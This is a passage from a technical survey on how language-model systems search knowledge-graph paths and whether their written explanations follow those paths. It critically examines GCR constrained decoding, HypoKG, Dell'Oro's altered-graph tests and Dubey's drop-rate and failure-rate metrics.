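One remedy is to penalize paths that pass through hubs. If a path's penalty is the total number of edges on its intermediate concepts, the cloudy-water path gets a penalty of 5 (three edges at runoff and two at cloudy water), while a path through a hub with 40 edges gets 40. The *PrimeKG Pathfinding Algorithm Benchmarking Project* compares five algorithms on a biomedical graph, two of which use penalties of this general kind. It checks the chosen paths against about 350 pairs, such as vitamin C and scurvy, whose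 mechanisms are already known. But a penalty can also steer the search away from the real mechanism, as it would in a collection of papers about rivers, where runoff itself would be a hub.

Sparse regions cause the opposite problem. Dubey's six main graphs, each built from at most ten papers, have 124 to 210 nodes and only 1.0 to 1.6 edges per node. The one on thermodynamics and aging has 147 nodes and 146 edges. If that graph is connected, there is exactly one path between any two concepts, even ignoring edge direction, so a search for varied paths between them can find only that one.

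Dubey's system also groups closely linked concepts into clusters and encourages the model to connect clusters that the papers leave separate. A user can choose a "lens" such as information theory, which the software adds to the graph as a new node so that shortest paths tend to run through it. A path through that node exists in the graph partly because the software added the node.

### Scoring paths by more than length

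Counting hops treats every edge as equally reliable. *DualResearch* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each edge a confidence between 0 and 1 and adds up the logarithms along a path, which ranks paths the same way as multiplying the confidences. It then subtracts a penalty for drifting off topic. If every edge in the reef graph had a confidence of 0.9, the product would be 0.73 for the three-hop path and 0.66 for the four-hop path, so the shorter path would rank higher. If the two edges at cloudy water had confidences of only 0.7, the product for the three-hop path would drop to 0.44 and the longer path would rank higher.

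This improves on counting hops, but the confidences cover only how reliable the extraction was and how well other sources support the edge, not whether the conditions in one paper match those in the next.

PathRAG, one of the systems TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues compare, sends out one unit of a "resource" from each concept in the question, shrinks it by a fixed factor at every hop, and ranks paths by the average amount along them. The researchers point out that a few separate paths can also be poorly suited to an answer that needs a whole neighborhood of the graph. An ecologist who wants to know every way that clearing forest might harm the reef needs both paths, regardless of their scores.

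Random sampling suits finding ideas better than answering a specific question. *SciAgents* (Ghafarollahi and Buehler, 2024) is an early system that looks for hidden connections in research on biologically inspired materials. According to *AI-Supervisor* (2026), *SciAgents* samples random paths from a prebuilt graph, and four agents turn them into research proposals of about 8,100 words. A path of a few concepts can supply only a small part of such a text, so most of a proposal's claims need support from elsewhere. *GraphAgents* (2026) sometimes exploits promising connections and sometimes explores new ones in its search for substitutes for PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals under regulatory scrutiny.

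### Prompts and restricted searches

The simplest way to hold a model to a path is to put the path in the prompt and tell the model to use nothing else. This can be done with any model, but the model can still add a step or leave one out. The path itself may also be wrong if a model proposed it. In RoG ("reasoning on graphs"), a trained model proposes sequences of relations, software looks for matching paths in the graph, and a second model answers from whatever the software finds. In the Politecnico di Milano master's thesis *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro found that 16% of the proposed sequences matched nothing in the graph.

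A stricter method, *Path-Constrained Retrieval* (Oladokun, 2025), limits what the system can retrieve. It picks a starting node, finds every node that can be reached by following the arrows, and runs an ordinary embedding search on those nodes only. Starting from soil runoff, the search could return nutrient load, cloudy water, algal growth and coral decline, but not forest clearing, because that arrow points from forest clearing to runoff. A question about what causes runoff would therefore fail from this starting point.

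Oladokun reports that 100% of the nodes the method retrieved were reachable from the starting node, compared with 24% to 32% for ordinary searches. The method's design guarantees the 100%. The share of relevant nodes that appeared in the top ten results is more informative, and on that measure the method scored 0.70, below the 0.72 to 0.80 of the ordinary searches. Oladokun writes that the method significantly outperformed a hybrid of keyword and embedding search, but in the paper's results the hybrid scored 0.10 higher, and the significance test confirms the hybrid's lead. The test graphs were synthetic, with 30 nodes each, and Oladokun warns that the method may retrieve too little from sparse or disconnected graphs.

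Even when such a search works well, it returns a set of connected concepts rather than a chain. The model still has to order them, and it could write that nutrient load directly causes coral decline.

### Letting the model write only paths that exist

*Constrained decoding* controls the writing itself. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. Software can remove options from that list before the model chooses. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, use this to prevent a model from writing a path that isn't in the graph. Their system, GCR, works in six steps:

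1. Software finds the concepts named in the question and collects every path of up to L hops that starts from them.
2. It writes each path as a line of text and splits the line into tokens.
3. It stores these token sequences in a *prefix tree*, which the researchers call a KG-Trie. Sequences that begin the same way share a branch until they diverge.
4. As the model writes a path, the software consults the tree before every token and allows only those that continue a stored path.
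5. Once the path is complete, the software lifts the restriction and the model writes a tentative answer.
6. The model produces ten paths and answers in parallel, and a second, general-purpose model reads them all and writes the final answer.

In symbols, the fourth step gives a path with tokens w₁, …, wₙ the following score for a question q:

∏ᵢ P(wᵢ | q, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) · C(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

P is the model's probability for the next token. C is 1 if the tokens so far form the beginning of a stored path and 0 otherwise, so a single forbidden token reduces the whole path's score to zero.

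In the reef example, once the model has written "forest clearing → soil runoff →", the tree has two branches, "nutrient load" and "cloudy water". If the model assigns a higher probability to "fertilizer", the software blocks that word, and the model must continue with one of the two branches even if it assigns both a low probability.

Luo and colleagues first released these results in October 2024, using models that are now old. They tested GCR on general questions about people, places and works, with Freebase as the graph. It found a correct answer for up to 92.6% of questions in a simpler set, WebQSP, and 75.8% in a harder one, CWQ. For correctly answered questions, they also checked whether the path was in the graph. With the constraint, every path was, again by construction. Without it, the share was 62.4% on WebQSP and 48.1% on CWQ, although the number of correct answers on CWQ hardly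 changed. For example, the unconstrained model wrote a path that gave the football player JaMarcus Russell's birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", so checking only the answer would not have revealed the invented path.

The constraint was far from enough by itself. The system found a correct answer for only 28% of WebQSP questions when an untrained Llama 3.1 8B model chose the paths, compared with 93% after training. The training examples were the shortest paths between each question's concepts and its answer, so the model probably also learned to prefer short paths. Few scientific fields have thousands of questions with known answers to train on. On 100 medical exam questions, adding the trained model and a medical graph raised the accuracy of general-purpose models by only two to four percentage points.

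### What the constraint guarantees

GCR guarantees that the path the model writes exists in the graph. Luo and colleagues define "zero hallucination" as this guarantee, and they acknowledge that a graph can be incomplete or wrong. If an extractor recorded P4's correlation as a cause, the prefix tree would contain the false edge and GCR would not stop the model from writing it.

A path can also exist in the graph without answering the question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, GCR followed a valid path to the jurisdiction of her office and answered "Queensland" instead of the electoral district of South Brisbane. In another case, the graph did not record who plays Ken Barlow in the television series *Coronation Street*, so GCR followed a path from the series to the character and answered "Ken Barlow". TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues call such failures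 silent because the output doesn't show whether the graph or the model was at fault. Letting the model reject every available path could reduce these failures, but the prefix tree doesn't include that option by default.

The guarantee also applies only to the path, because the model writes both the tentative answer and the final answer without constraints. In a scientific system the explanation appears in these answers, so the model could copy the four-hop path perfectly and then explain a different one.

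### Why systems limit hops and paths

GCR's first step collects only paths of at most L hops, because the number of paths can grow very quickly with length. If every concept has b outgoing edges, up to b^L paths of L hops start from each concept. With ten edges per concept, there are up to 100 paths of two hops, 10,000 of four and a million of six. Systems therefore cap the number of hops, keep only the best few candidates at each stage, or stop after a fixed amount of searching.

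This is much less of a problem for small graphs. Dubey's graphs average about 1.3 edges per concept, so the formula gives about three paths at four hops and six at six hops. Hubs push the real numbers higher, but the computation needed for graphs of this size is probably not a good reason for a tight limit.

Luo and colleagues limited GCR to two hops because results on WebQSP were best there and declined at three and four, which they attribute to noise from longer paths. But their breakdown of that test set lists no questions that need three or more hops, so longer paths could add little except noise. The tree took up only 7.5 megabytes at four hops, so its size was not the obstacle either. A two-hop limit may therefore suit WebQSP but be too low for scientific questions.

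On CWQ, which does include longer questions, GCR's F1 score for finding the right answers fell from 62.4 on two-hop questions to 43.8 on questions with three or more hops. The limit may explain part of this drop, because the tree had no paths that long. RoG's score fell by a similar amount, from 58.5 to 37.8, so the longer questions were probably harder in other ways too.

The number of candidate paths involves a similar choice. As Luo and colleagues raised it from 1 to 20, GCR found a correct answer more often, but the time per question rose from 1.4 to 7.8 seconds. F1 was highest at 10 paths, because further paths added more wrong answers than right ones.

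For the ecologist's question, a limit of two hops would leave no path to coral decline. Three hops would allow only the path through cloudy water, and four would also allow the path through algae. With a limit of three, the answer would not mention algae, and a reader could not tell that the graph contained that path. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues describe this as a failure of the search budget rather than of knowledge. A system should therefore record whether its search stopped because no paths were left or because it reached a limit, and tell the user if it reached a limit.

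Another option is to divide the question into shorter steps, which Luo and colleagues suggest for complex questions. A system could first search for paths from forest clearing to nutrient load, then for paths from nutrient load to coral decline. With ten edges per concept, two two-hop searches cover about 200 paths, compared with 10,000 for one four-hop search. However, the midpoint, here nutrient load, has to be chosen before the search begins.

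### Graphs that contradict what the model knows

In a thesis, Dell'Oro tested how well models keep to a graph that is deliberately wrong. Dell'Oro made four altered copies of the graphs for 1,462 WebQSP questions, replacing the correct answer wherever it appeared. A model wrote most of the replacements, guided by an example in which Benjamin Franklin becomes "Thomas Washington" (a slight change), "Yi Zhou" (a significant one) or "Benjamjam Franklerford" (a comical one). The fourth copy used meaningless strings of characters for most answers.

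The thesis compared GCR, RoG and ToG, or "think on graph", in which a model explores the graph step by step. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, produced the final answers in all three. For GCR and RoG, the prompt stated that the answer might seem incorrect or incomprehensible and included an instruction to rely only on the paths.

| Graph | GCR: answer follows the graph | GCR: original answer | RoG: answer follows the graph | RoG: original answer |
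|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87% | – | 80% | – |
| Slight changes | 64% | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| Significant changes | 52% | 11% | 39% | 20% |
| Comical changes | 63% | 10% | 42% | 25% |
| Meaningless strings | 24% | 21% | 7% | 35% |

The remaining answers matched neither the altered graph nor the original one. ToG is not in the table because it found no path for about 77% of the questions. With the larger GPT-4.1, it still found no path for about half.

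Every path GCR wrote existed in the graph, even when the graph had been altered, so its guarantee held. But its answers followed the graph less reliably as the content became stranger, except for the comical changes. Answers that gave the original fact instead were true but not grounded in the path.

The results also show how errors in the graph can affect answers. Dell'Oro looked separately at questions that GPT-4.1-nano could answer correctly without a graph and for which GCR had found a correct path. After slight changes to the graph, the model replaced its correct answer with the graph's false one in 72% of these cases. A plausible wrong name is probably closer to a real extraction error than a comical one is, so an error in a concept graph could often reach the answer even when the model can answer correctly without the graph.

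A larger model, GPT-4.1, helped less than one might expect. With it, GCR's answers followed the graph 60% of the time after slight changes and 41% of the time with meaningless strings. Because of the cost, Dell'Oro ran this model on only 86 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The scoring compared strings of text, which also introduced errors. Of 100 sampled answers that it marked wrong in a test without a graph, 44 were acceptable.

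Most of the errors arose after the path was complete. With GPT-4.1-nano, GCR had at least one correct path in 70% to 81% of the cases where its final answer was wrong or departed from the graph. Better paths would therefore have fixed fewer than a third of these errors, and stricter constraints on the path would have fixed none, because every path was already valid.

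## Checking that the written explanation follows the path

In Dell'Oro's tests, a model often received a valid path and gave an answer that did not come from it. Those answers were short names, so software could compare them with the graph. An explanation several sentences long is harder to check. A model that receives the four-hop path from forest clearing to coral decline was probably trained on text about forests, rivers and reefs, so it could write a convincing account from the two endpoints alone. The account might even contain the same steps as the path.

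*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows how far a model's answers can diverge from its written reasoning. In one test, Qwen3-4B turned school math problems into graphs of operations, under rules that changed what the operations meant. Running the model's graphs gave the right answer under the new rules 44.3% of the time. The model's own written answers were right only 0.2% of the time, but 42.0% of them matched the answers to the original problems. The model had apparently solved the problems in the usual way, or remembered them, and ignored its graphs.

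### Endpoints alone or the whole path

In *HypoKG*, Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026) tested what the middle of a path contributes to a scientific hypothesis. They combined three biological databases into one graph and chose 550 paths, each leading from an enzyme to a rare disease. For 94.5% of the paths, they found no PubMed article that mentioned both the enzyme and the disease. Six models each wrote one hypothesis per path under each of four conditions, for a total of 13,200. Judge models scored each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including *evidence proportionality*, how well the strength of a claim matches the evidence the writing model had.

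| Information in the prompt | Relevance | Mechanism | Testability | Novelty | Evidence proportionality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme only | 1.01 | 3.09 | 4.04 | 2.74 | 1.55 | 12.43 |
| Full path, "compression" prompt | 2.91 | 3.18 | 3.47 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 15.14 |
| Full path, "interpretation" prompt | 2.90 | 3.16 | 3.42 | 2.70 | 2.78 | 14.96 |
| Enzyme and disease only | 3.37 | 3.23 | 3.92 | 3.58 | 2.58 | 16.68 |

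Models given only the enzyme tended to write about common diseases such as Alzheimer's disease or type 2 diabetes. Models given the enzyme and the name of the disease, without the path between them, had the highest total score of any experimental condition. Providing the full path improved on these endpoints only in evidence proportionality, by 0.23 and 0.20 points. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that providing paths helps keep models' claims within what the evidence supports.

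Part of both results probably comes from the instructions and the scoring rules. In the endpoint-only prompt, the model was instructed to connect the enzyme to the named disease. In the compression prompt, it was instructed to pick the single most meaningful step and not to narrate the path, and the interpretation prompt added that it need not connect the two ends. A model that followed the compression or interpretation prompt could therefore lose points for relevance. About half of the endpoint-only condition's lead over the compression prompt came from novelty, and a model that is allowed to invent the steps has more room to be novel.

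The scoring rules for evidence proportionality also differed between conditions. If the model had not seen the path, a hypothesis that stated an unsupported mechanism without admitting uncertainty could score at most 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B averaged 2.99 and 2.98 when given only the endpoints, so this cap may have lowered their averages. GPT-4o accounts for much of the remaining difference. Its hypotheses also had a different main judge, because GPT-4o judged the other five models and could not judge itself. Without GPT-4o, the advantage of the full path shrinks to 0.12 points for the compression prompt and 0.04 for the interpretation prompt.

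Human experts saw a much larger difference. Three scientists with PhDs rated evidence proportionality on 55 of the paths without knowing which condition each hypothesis came from. They gave the full-path hypotheses averages of 3.48 and 3.18, compared with 2.11 for endpoints only. The full-path hypotheses beat the endpoint-only ones on 90.3% of paths, and all three experts flagged the endpoint-only hypothesis as speculative on 50 of the 55. These ratings are better evidence than the judge models' scores, but the experts may have recognized some of the conditions because the interpretation prompt asked for a separate rationale that discussed the path.

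### What the shuffled paths establish

Because the prompts differed in their instructions, Okonkwo and colleagues also ran a control that changed only the path. They kept the two full-path prompts and the path's endpoints but shuffled the concepts in between. The reef path might become forest clearing → algal growth → soil runoff → nutrient load → coral decline, which keeps every concept but only one of the original links.

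The control covered the 518 paths with at least three middle concepts. Evidence proportionality fell by 0.793 points with the compression prompt (from 2.805 to 2.012) and by 0.592 with the interpretation prompt, while novelty barely changed. These decreases match the averages for the five models other than GPT-4o. With GPT-4o included, the average decreases are 0.777 and 0.606.

Since the instructions, concepts and endpoints stayed the same, the change in the order of the concepts must have caused the fall. Most models were therefore using the order of the path, not just mentioning its concepts. The fall ranged from 1.110 points for Qwen3-235B with the compression prompt to 0.023 for BioMistral-7B with the interpretation prompt. BioMistral's fall is no larger than chance would produce, so its explanations apparently never depended on the order.

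The control is good evidence that paths influence what models write, but it can't show that the models follow them hop by hop. A score could fall because the model repeated a false link, or because it ignored a path that made no sense and wrote from memory. Even with the original paths, the hypotheses mentioned only 31% to 34% of the middle concepts, which is unsurprising because the prompts asked for one focused claim.

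Replacing the graph with a different valid one avoids nonsensical paths. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B a causal graph of lettered variables and a claim to check against it. When they substituted a valid graph that reversed the correct answer, the model changed its answer in 173 of 192 cases (90.1%). Listing the same links in a different order changed only two answers.

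The model followed the graph much less closely when the prompt also contained the original problem, which contradicted the new graph. Only 28.1% of its answers switched. A RAG system that shows the model both a path and passages from the papers also gives it two sources that may conflict. Relying on the passage can help when it is right and the graph is wrong, but then the path may have little effect on the explanation.

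How much a model uses a graph also depends on the model. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues, 2026) used 100 problems in battery science to compare hypotheses that models wrote from a relevant graph with those they wrote from a random one. Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated 29 percentage points more of the supplied concepts when the graph was relevant. The difference was 4 points for Llama-3.1-70B and less than 1 for Mistral-7B. Without any graph, the models still produced much of the relevant graph's content from memory, so finding a path's concepts in an explanation is weak evidence that the model used the path.

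### Longer paths and forgotten endpoints

HypoKG also has a result on path length that is easy to misread. Okonkwo and colleagues counted *crossings* (steps between different domains, such as enzyme kinetics and disease mechanisms) rather than hops. They defined a path's gain as the total score with the interpretation prompt minus the total score with the enzyme alone. The table adds two comparisons calculated from the same scores.

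| Crossings | Interpretation prompt vs. enzyme only | Compression prompt vs. enzyme only | Interpretation prompt vs. endpoints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2.83 | +3.03 | −1.44 |
| 4 | +4.72 | +5.81 | +0.19 |
| 5 | +2.17 | +2.33 | −2.08 |
| 6 | +2.51 | +2.61 | −1.32 |
| 7 | +1.72 | +1.58 | −2.64 |
| 8 | +0.33 | +2.00 | −3.00 |
| 9 | +2.11 | +1.17 | −2.22 |

The published gain peaks at four crossings, almost disappears at eight and rises again at nine. Its correlation with the number of crossings is −0.223, so crossings account for only about 5% of the variation. The low point at eight doesn't appear with the compression prompt. It may also come from a single path, because all four average scores at eight crossings are multiples of one-sixth, as they would be for one path and six models. The averages at nine are consistent with three paths.

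More importantly, the gain is a difference in total rubric score, not in support. The baseline model did not know which disease to write about, so part of the gain comes from naming the disease. The result is therefore not evidence that longer paths lead to more unsupported claims. A later section examines other evidence on depth.

Okonkwo and colleagues noticed a problem with long paths that they call *local subgraph collapse*, in which the model writes up the strongest link and leaves out the enzyme or the disease. A worked example in their scoring guide shows something similar on a short path, which runs from the gene CDO1 through a metabolic pathway to the gene AGXT and then to a rare kidney disease. The hypothesis explains how faulty AGXT causes the disease, which is textbook knowledge, and describes CDO1 as tangential. In the reef example, the model might write a sound paragraph about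 nutrients and algae that never mentions forests.

Every claim in such a paragraph could be supported, so a support score would miss the problem. Software can catch many cases by checking whether both endpoints appear in the text. In HypoKG, about 12% to 13% of the full-path hypotheses did not name the disease, compared with 4% of the endpoint-only ones. Some of these omissions may be due to the instruction to focus on one part of the path.

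### Why models lose the middle of a path

Models often fail to connect facts that are already in the text they are given. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026) tested KET-RAG, a graph-based system, on three sets of 500 general-knowledge questions that require several facts. The retrieved text contained the correct answer for 77% to 91% of the questions, but Llama-3.1-8B answered only 24% to 67% correctly. In 73% to 84% of its errors, the answer was in the retrieved text.

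An answer can appear in the text even if a fact needed to reach it is missing. Zarrinkia and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting a question as covered only if the text also contained every intermediate entity. Reasoning failures still outnumbered retrieval failures in five of six comparisons.

However, many of these errors were refusals. On the hardest set, the 8B model declined to answer 52% of the questions, and these refusals made up about two-thirds of its errors. A refusal isn't a grounding failure, because the model has missed a connection without inventing one. Accuracy rose by 2 to 14 percentage points when the model was prompted to write the question as a series of linked facts and fill them in one by one.

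Memorized shortcuts are another possible cause. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, trained small language models on paths from artificial graphs and observed two kinds of error:

- **Path reuse.** The prompt lists the available links, but the model uses a link it memorized from other examples. This happened early in training, and it persisted when the model had few examples to learn from.
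- **Path compression.** The model recalls a path from memory and skips one or more steps. This grew worse with further training. On graphs with 50 clusters of nodes, the share of fully valid paths fell from 97% to 85%.

Dai and colleagues suggest that compression happens because a model learns which concepts appear near each other as well as which ones are directly linked. In simplified form, the model's probability of moving from concept v to concept u is

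P(u | v) ≈ α₁T₁(v, u) + α₂T₂(v, u) + α₃T₃(v, u) + …

Here Tₖ(v, u) is the probability of getting from v to u in exactly k steps, and the weights αₖ add up to 1. If u often appears two or three steps after v, its total can exceed that of the true next concept, and the model skips straight to u. For example, "nutrient load" may follow "forest clearing" so often in environmental writing that a model leaves out the intermediate step, runoff.

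The models tended to skip concepts with few links, including those that bridged two clusters, and jump to well-connected ones. That would be a serious weakness in literature-based discovery, where the bridge between two fields is often the new idea, as blood viscosity was for Swanson. But these were small models trained on artificial graphs, so the experiments can't show how often a large model skips steps in a path it has been given. Path reuse is the closer parallel because the links were in the prompt.

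Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, looked for internal signs of such errors when a model reads a graph as lines of text. They use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer. They had Llama-2-7B answer movie questions from lists of facts, and measured how much of its attention went to the facts on the shortest path from question to answer and how closely its internal state resembled the supplied facts. On two-hop questions, 54% of answers were wrong when attention to the shortest path was high and resemblance was low, compared with 15% when attention was more spread out and resemblance was high.

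These are correlations, and neither signal predicted errors well by itself. But the shortest path in this study led to the correct answer, so the model could attend closely to the right path and still answer incorrectly. Attention to a path is therefore poor evidence that the model followed it.

### Testing your own system

A builder can test whether explanations depend on the path by changing the path and comparing what the model writes:

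1. **Measure ordinary variation.** Run each question twice with the original path. Later differences matter only if they are larger than the difference between these two runs.
2. **Hide the path.** Replace it with a note that no path is available, and keep every other instruction the same.
3. **Shuffle the path.** Keep the endpoints and rearrange the concepts between them, so that the links change.
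4. **Delete a middle concept.** Remove the links on both sides of it too, and leave a gap. Joining its neighbors would create a link that no paper supports.
5. **Compare the written chains.** Check which concepts and links appear in each explanation, as well as whether the conclusion changed.

If the prompt also contains passages from the papers, the builder should run the tests with and without them. Otherwise, a model could restore "algal growth" by reading P3, and the builder might wrongly conclude that the model remembered it.

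Both versions of the test need the same instructions because instructions can have a larger effect than the path. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, found that, with no facts in the prompt, telling models to use only the provided facts cut their average F1 score from 0.299 to 0.035. An early version of the study gave this instruction only when the graph was present, which made graphs appear harmful on three- and four-hop questions, a finding Canedo retracted. Builders should run the hidden-path test with the strict instruction in both versions to see whether the model abstains, then without it in both to see what the model writes from memory.

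Shuffling also has to change the links themselves. Canedo found that reordering a list of intact triples had no measurable effect on answers, as one would hope, since the facts are the same in any order.

For the four-hop reef path, the results might look like this:

| Change | A model that relies on the path | A model that relies on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the path | Abstains or writes a different chain | Writes much the same chain |
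| Shuffle the middle | Follows the odd order or points out that it makes no sense | Restores the usual order without comment |
| Delete "algal growth" | Leaves a gap or abstains | Mentions algae anyway |

A builder can measure this by counting the share of the original path's hops that appear in the written chain, with the path shown and with it hidden. If an explanation contains three of the four reef hops with the path and two without it, the path added only one hop. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Matters*, use a path edit distance, which measures how much one path differs from another. They found that the model with the best answers did not always follow paths best, so a builder should score both answers and path-following. Drop rate, which the next section explains, compares only lengths.

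It also helps to have the model list the identifiers of the links it used, as in the pilot study *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026). Software can then compare the list with the graph. But a model can copy identifiers from the prompt without using the links, so the list can't replace the deletion test.

If deleting a concept from the path changes the answer, the concept influenced the answer, whether or not it helped. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exam question about how to classify a newborn's condition. With the full path, the system answered "an association". After the researchers deleted the middle concept, it answered "a sequence", the correct term.

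An unchanged conclusion is also hard to interpret. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) counts a step as faithful only if altering it changes the final answer. If "algal growth" is deleted, the model might reach the same conclusion about coral by switching to the route through cloudy water. The rule would then count algae as unused, even if the first explanation had relied on it. Comparing the two written chains would reveal the switch.

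## Scoring chains with drop rate and failure rate

Comparing the length of the path a system selected with the length of the chain it wrote takes less compute than changing the path and rerunning the model several times per question. Dubey scored SciNets this way, using two measures, drop rate and failure rate. A strategy that selects longer, more varied paths failed on 43% of questions, while one that selects the shortest path never failed. Because the measures compare only lengths, they can't show whether the papers supported the longer chains less well.

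### How SciNets produces a chain

SciNets handles questions that span fields, such as whether thermodynamics can explain aging. For each question, it builds a small concept graph from at most ten papers. An agent then uses software tools to look up the most central concepts, expand the area around them and search for paths. The agent also tries to bridge *structural holes*, which are gaps between clusters of concepts that the papers don't connect.

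Once the system has its paths, the model describes them in prose as mechanisms. The system also gathers evidence for and against each hypothesis, marks what is uncertain, and has the model rate the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and testability. When asked what might link gut microbes to neurodevelopmental disorders, SciNets proposed that a disturbed gut releases more bacterial vesicles (tiny membrane packets). These would carry RNA from mother to fetus and reprogram the cells that develop into neurons.

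Nobody knows whether this is true. Dubey decided against scoring correctness because the right answer to such a question is often unknowable in advance, and because a correctness score could reward a system for cautiously restating what a field already accepts. That is a fair argument against scoring correctness, but it doesn't apply to scoring support. An evaluator can check whether a paper reports that bacterial vesicles cross the placenta without knowing whether the vesicles cause any disorder.

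In one part of the study, six questions went through the whole system. In the other, 14 different questions, from machine learning, biology and climate science, each went through four strategies, for a total of 56 runs.

### Two measures of length

*Symbolic depth* is the average length of the paths selected from the graph, and *grounded depth* is the average length of the written chains. The two scores are:

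- drop rate = max(0, 1 − grounded depth / symbolic depth)
- failure rate = written chains with fewer than two nodes / all written chains

An empty chain counts as a written chain of length zero. The threshold is two nodes because a single concept can't form a link.

Suppose two systems each receive three paths of length 5:

| Lengths of the written chains | Grounded depth | Drop rate | Failure rate |
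|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 1/3 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

One system wrote complete chains for two of the three paths and nothing for the third. The other wrote a shortened chain for each path. Both systems have the same drop rate, but their builders have different problems to fix, so readers need the failure rate as well to tell the two cases apart.

The drop rate also depends on whether length is counted in nodes or hops. The two-node threshold suggests that lengths count nodes, in which case a path of length 5 has four hops. If a model leaves one concept out of the four-hop reef path, the drop rate is 1/5 counted in nodes and 1/4 counted in hops. Anyone who publishes these scores should give the unit.

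### Four strategies on 14 questions

The table shows Dubey's averages. The last column converts the failure rates into counts, on the assumption of one run per question and strategy.

| Strategy | Symbolic depth | Grounded depth | Drop rate | Failure rate | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied paths (limited overlap) | 5.14 | 3.14 | 40.5% | 42.9% | 6 of 14 |
| Shortest path | 3.21 | 3.07 | 4.5% | 0% | 0 of 14 |
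| Random walk | 5.00 | 0.93 | 81.4% | 71.4% | 10 of 14 |
| Ordinary RAG, no graph | 5.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% | 14 of 14 |

The assumption also fits the other columns, because every average depth matches a whole number divided by 14. For the varied strategy, the total depth is 72 for the paths and 44 for the written chains.

Dubey concludes that there is an "Alignment Frontier", a threshold of path complexity beyond which the model often cannot reproduce the path faithfully in prose. The results support this well. All four strategies used the same 14 questions. The model could clearly write up a short path, since the shortest-path chains were almost as long as their paths and none failed. When paths were about two steps longer, six of 14 chains failed. Random walks also produced long paths, but were less constrained to steps that made sense together, and their results were even worse.

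The proposed explanation is also reasonable. According to Dubey, chains break most often where a path crosses a wide structural hole, because the papers on either side cover little of what lies between and the model has nothing to explain the jump with. Leaving the chain empty at such a point is safer than making up a mechanism. On this view, a builder who wants unfamiliar connections has to accept some failures, each a useful warning that the literature may not yet support the connection.

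### Links that neither measure checks

Grounded depth does not measure whether a chain is grounded as defined above. Neither score involves comparing the chain's claims with the papers, or even its concepts with those in the path. Suppose the model receives the four-hop path from forest clearing to coral decline and writes that clearing forest warms the water, which causes bleaching, then disease, then coral decline. The drop rate is zero because the path and the chain both have five nodes. But they share only their endpoints, and none of the four invented papers mentions warming, bleaching or disease.

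A chain with extra links also gets a perfect score, because the formula never goes below zero. Two of the six system-level questions got a drop rate of 0.00 this way. For thermodynamics and aging, the symbolic depth was 3.6 and the grounded depth 4.67, so the chains were 30% longer than the paths. For gut microbes, the depths were 3.2 and 4.33, a difference of 35%. Dubey calls this "grounding amplification" and describes it as disciplined elaboration where the evidence is dense. That description could be right if the papers contain the extra steps. But if the model added them from memory, they are unsupported claims in a chain with perfect scores.

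Another possible explanation is that the two averages cover different sets. The six symbolic depths are all multiples of one-fifth, and the grounded depths above zero are all multiples of one-third, as they would be if each question had five paths but only three written chains. For thermodynamics, five paths with 18 nodes in total could include three with 14 nodes between them, and copying those three exactly would give a grounded depth of 4.67 with no added links.

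The same explanation doesn't fully work for gut microbes. If lengths count nodes, the five paths there would have 16 nodes in total. The two paths that were not written up would have at least four, leaving at most 12 for the other three. The three written chains have 13, so at least one would be longer than its path. The published averages can't show whether a paper supports the addition.

Copying a false edge exactly also gives a drop rate of zero. Dubey acknowledges that errors in extracting relations can carry through to the output.

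### Empty chains and refusals

Dubey calls the empty chains abstentions rather than malfunctions. In Dubey's account, the system finds valid paths and considers causal explanations for them, but does not commit to one because the evidence is too thin. Each empty chain still gets the worst possible score, a drop rate of 1 and a failure. A system that left six doubtful chains empty would therefore score worse than one that filled all six with invented steps.

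The empty chains may not all have been refusals, either. The table gives the six system-level questions in shortened form. The edges per node are each graph's published edge count divided by its published node count.

| Question | Edges per node | Symbolic depth | Grounded depth | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can synaptic plasticity and neural aging inform work on forgetting in neural networks? | 1.3 | 4.8 | 4.67 | 0.03 |
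| Can thermodynamics explain aging? | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.67 | 0.00 |
| Why do studies disagree on whether fasting improves cognition? | 1.2 | 3.4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Why do climate models predict different warming from similar emissions? | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| What does information theory reveal about Alzheimer's disease? | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| What could link gut microbes to neurodevelopmental disorders? | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.33 | 0.00 |

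Two of the three failed questions ask why studies or models disagree. A good answer to the fasting question might be that the studies used different cognitive tests or enrolled people of different ages. This explains the disagreement but isn't a chain of causes from fasting to cognition, so a scorer that looks for such a chain would find none. The form of the question may therefore have affected the result more than the evidence did.

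Dubey attributes the failures to sparse evidence and abstract connections, but the graphs don't clearly support this. The fasting graph was the largest of the six, and the Alzheimer's graph had nearly the most edges per node. The sparsest graph was for thermodynamics and aging, which had no drop. The paper's discussion cites the physics of aging as an abstract field where breaks were more likely, but its results list that question as highly stable. Dubey may have meant the density of the wider literature rather than that of the graph, but the study did not measure the literature's density.

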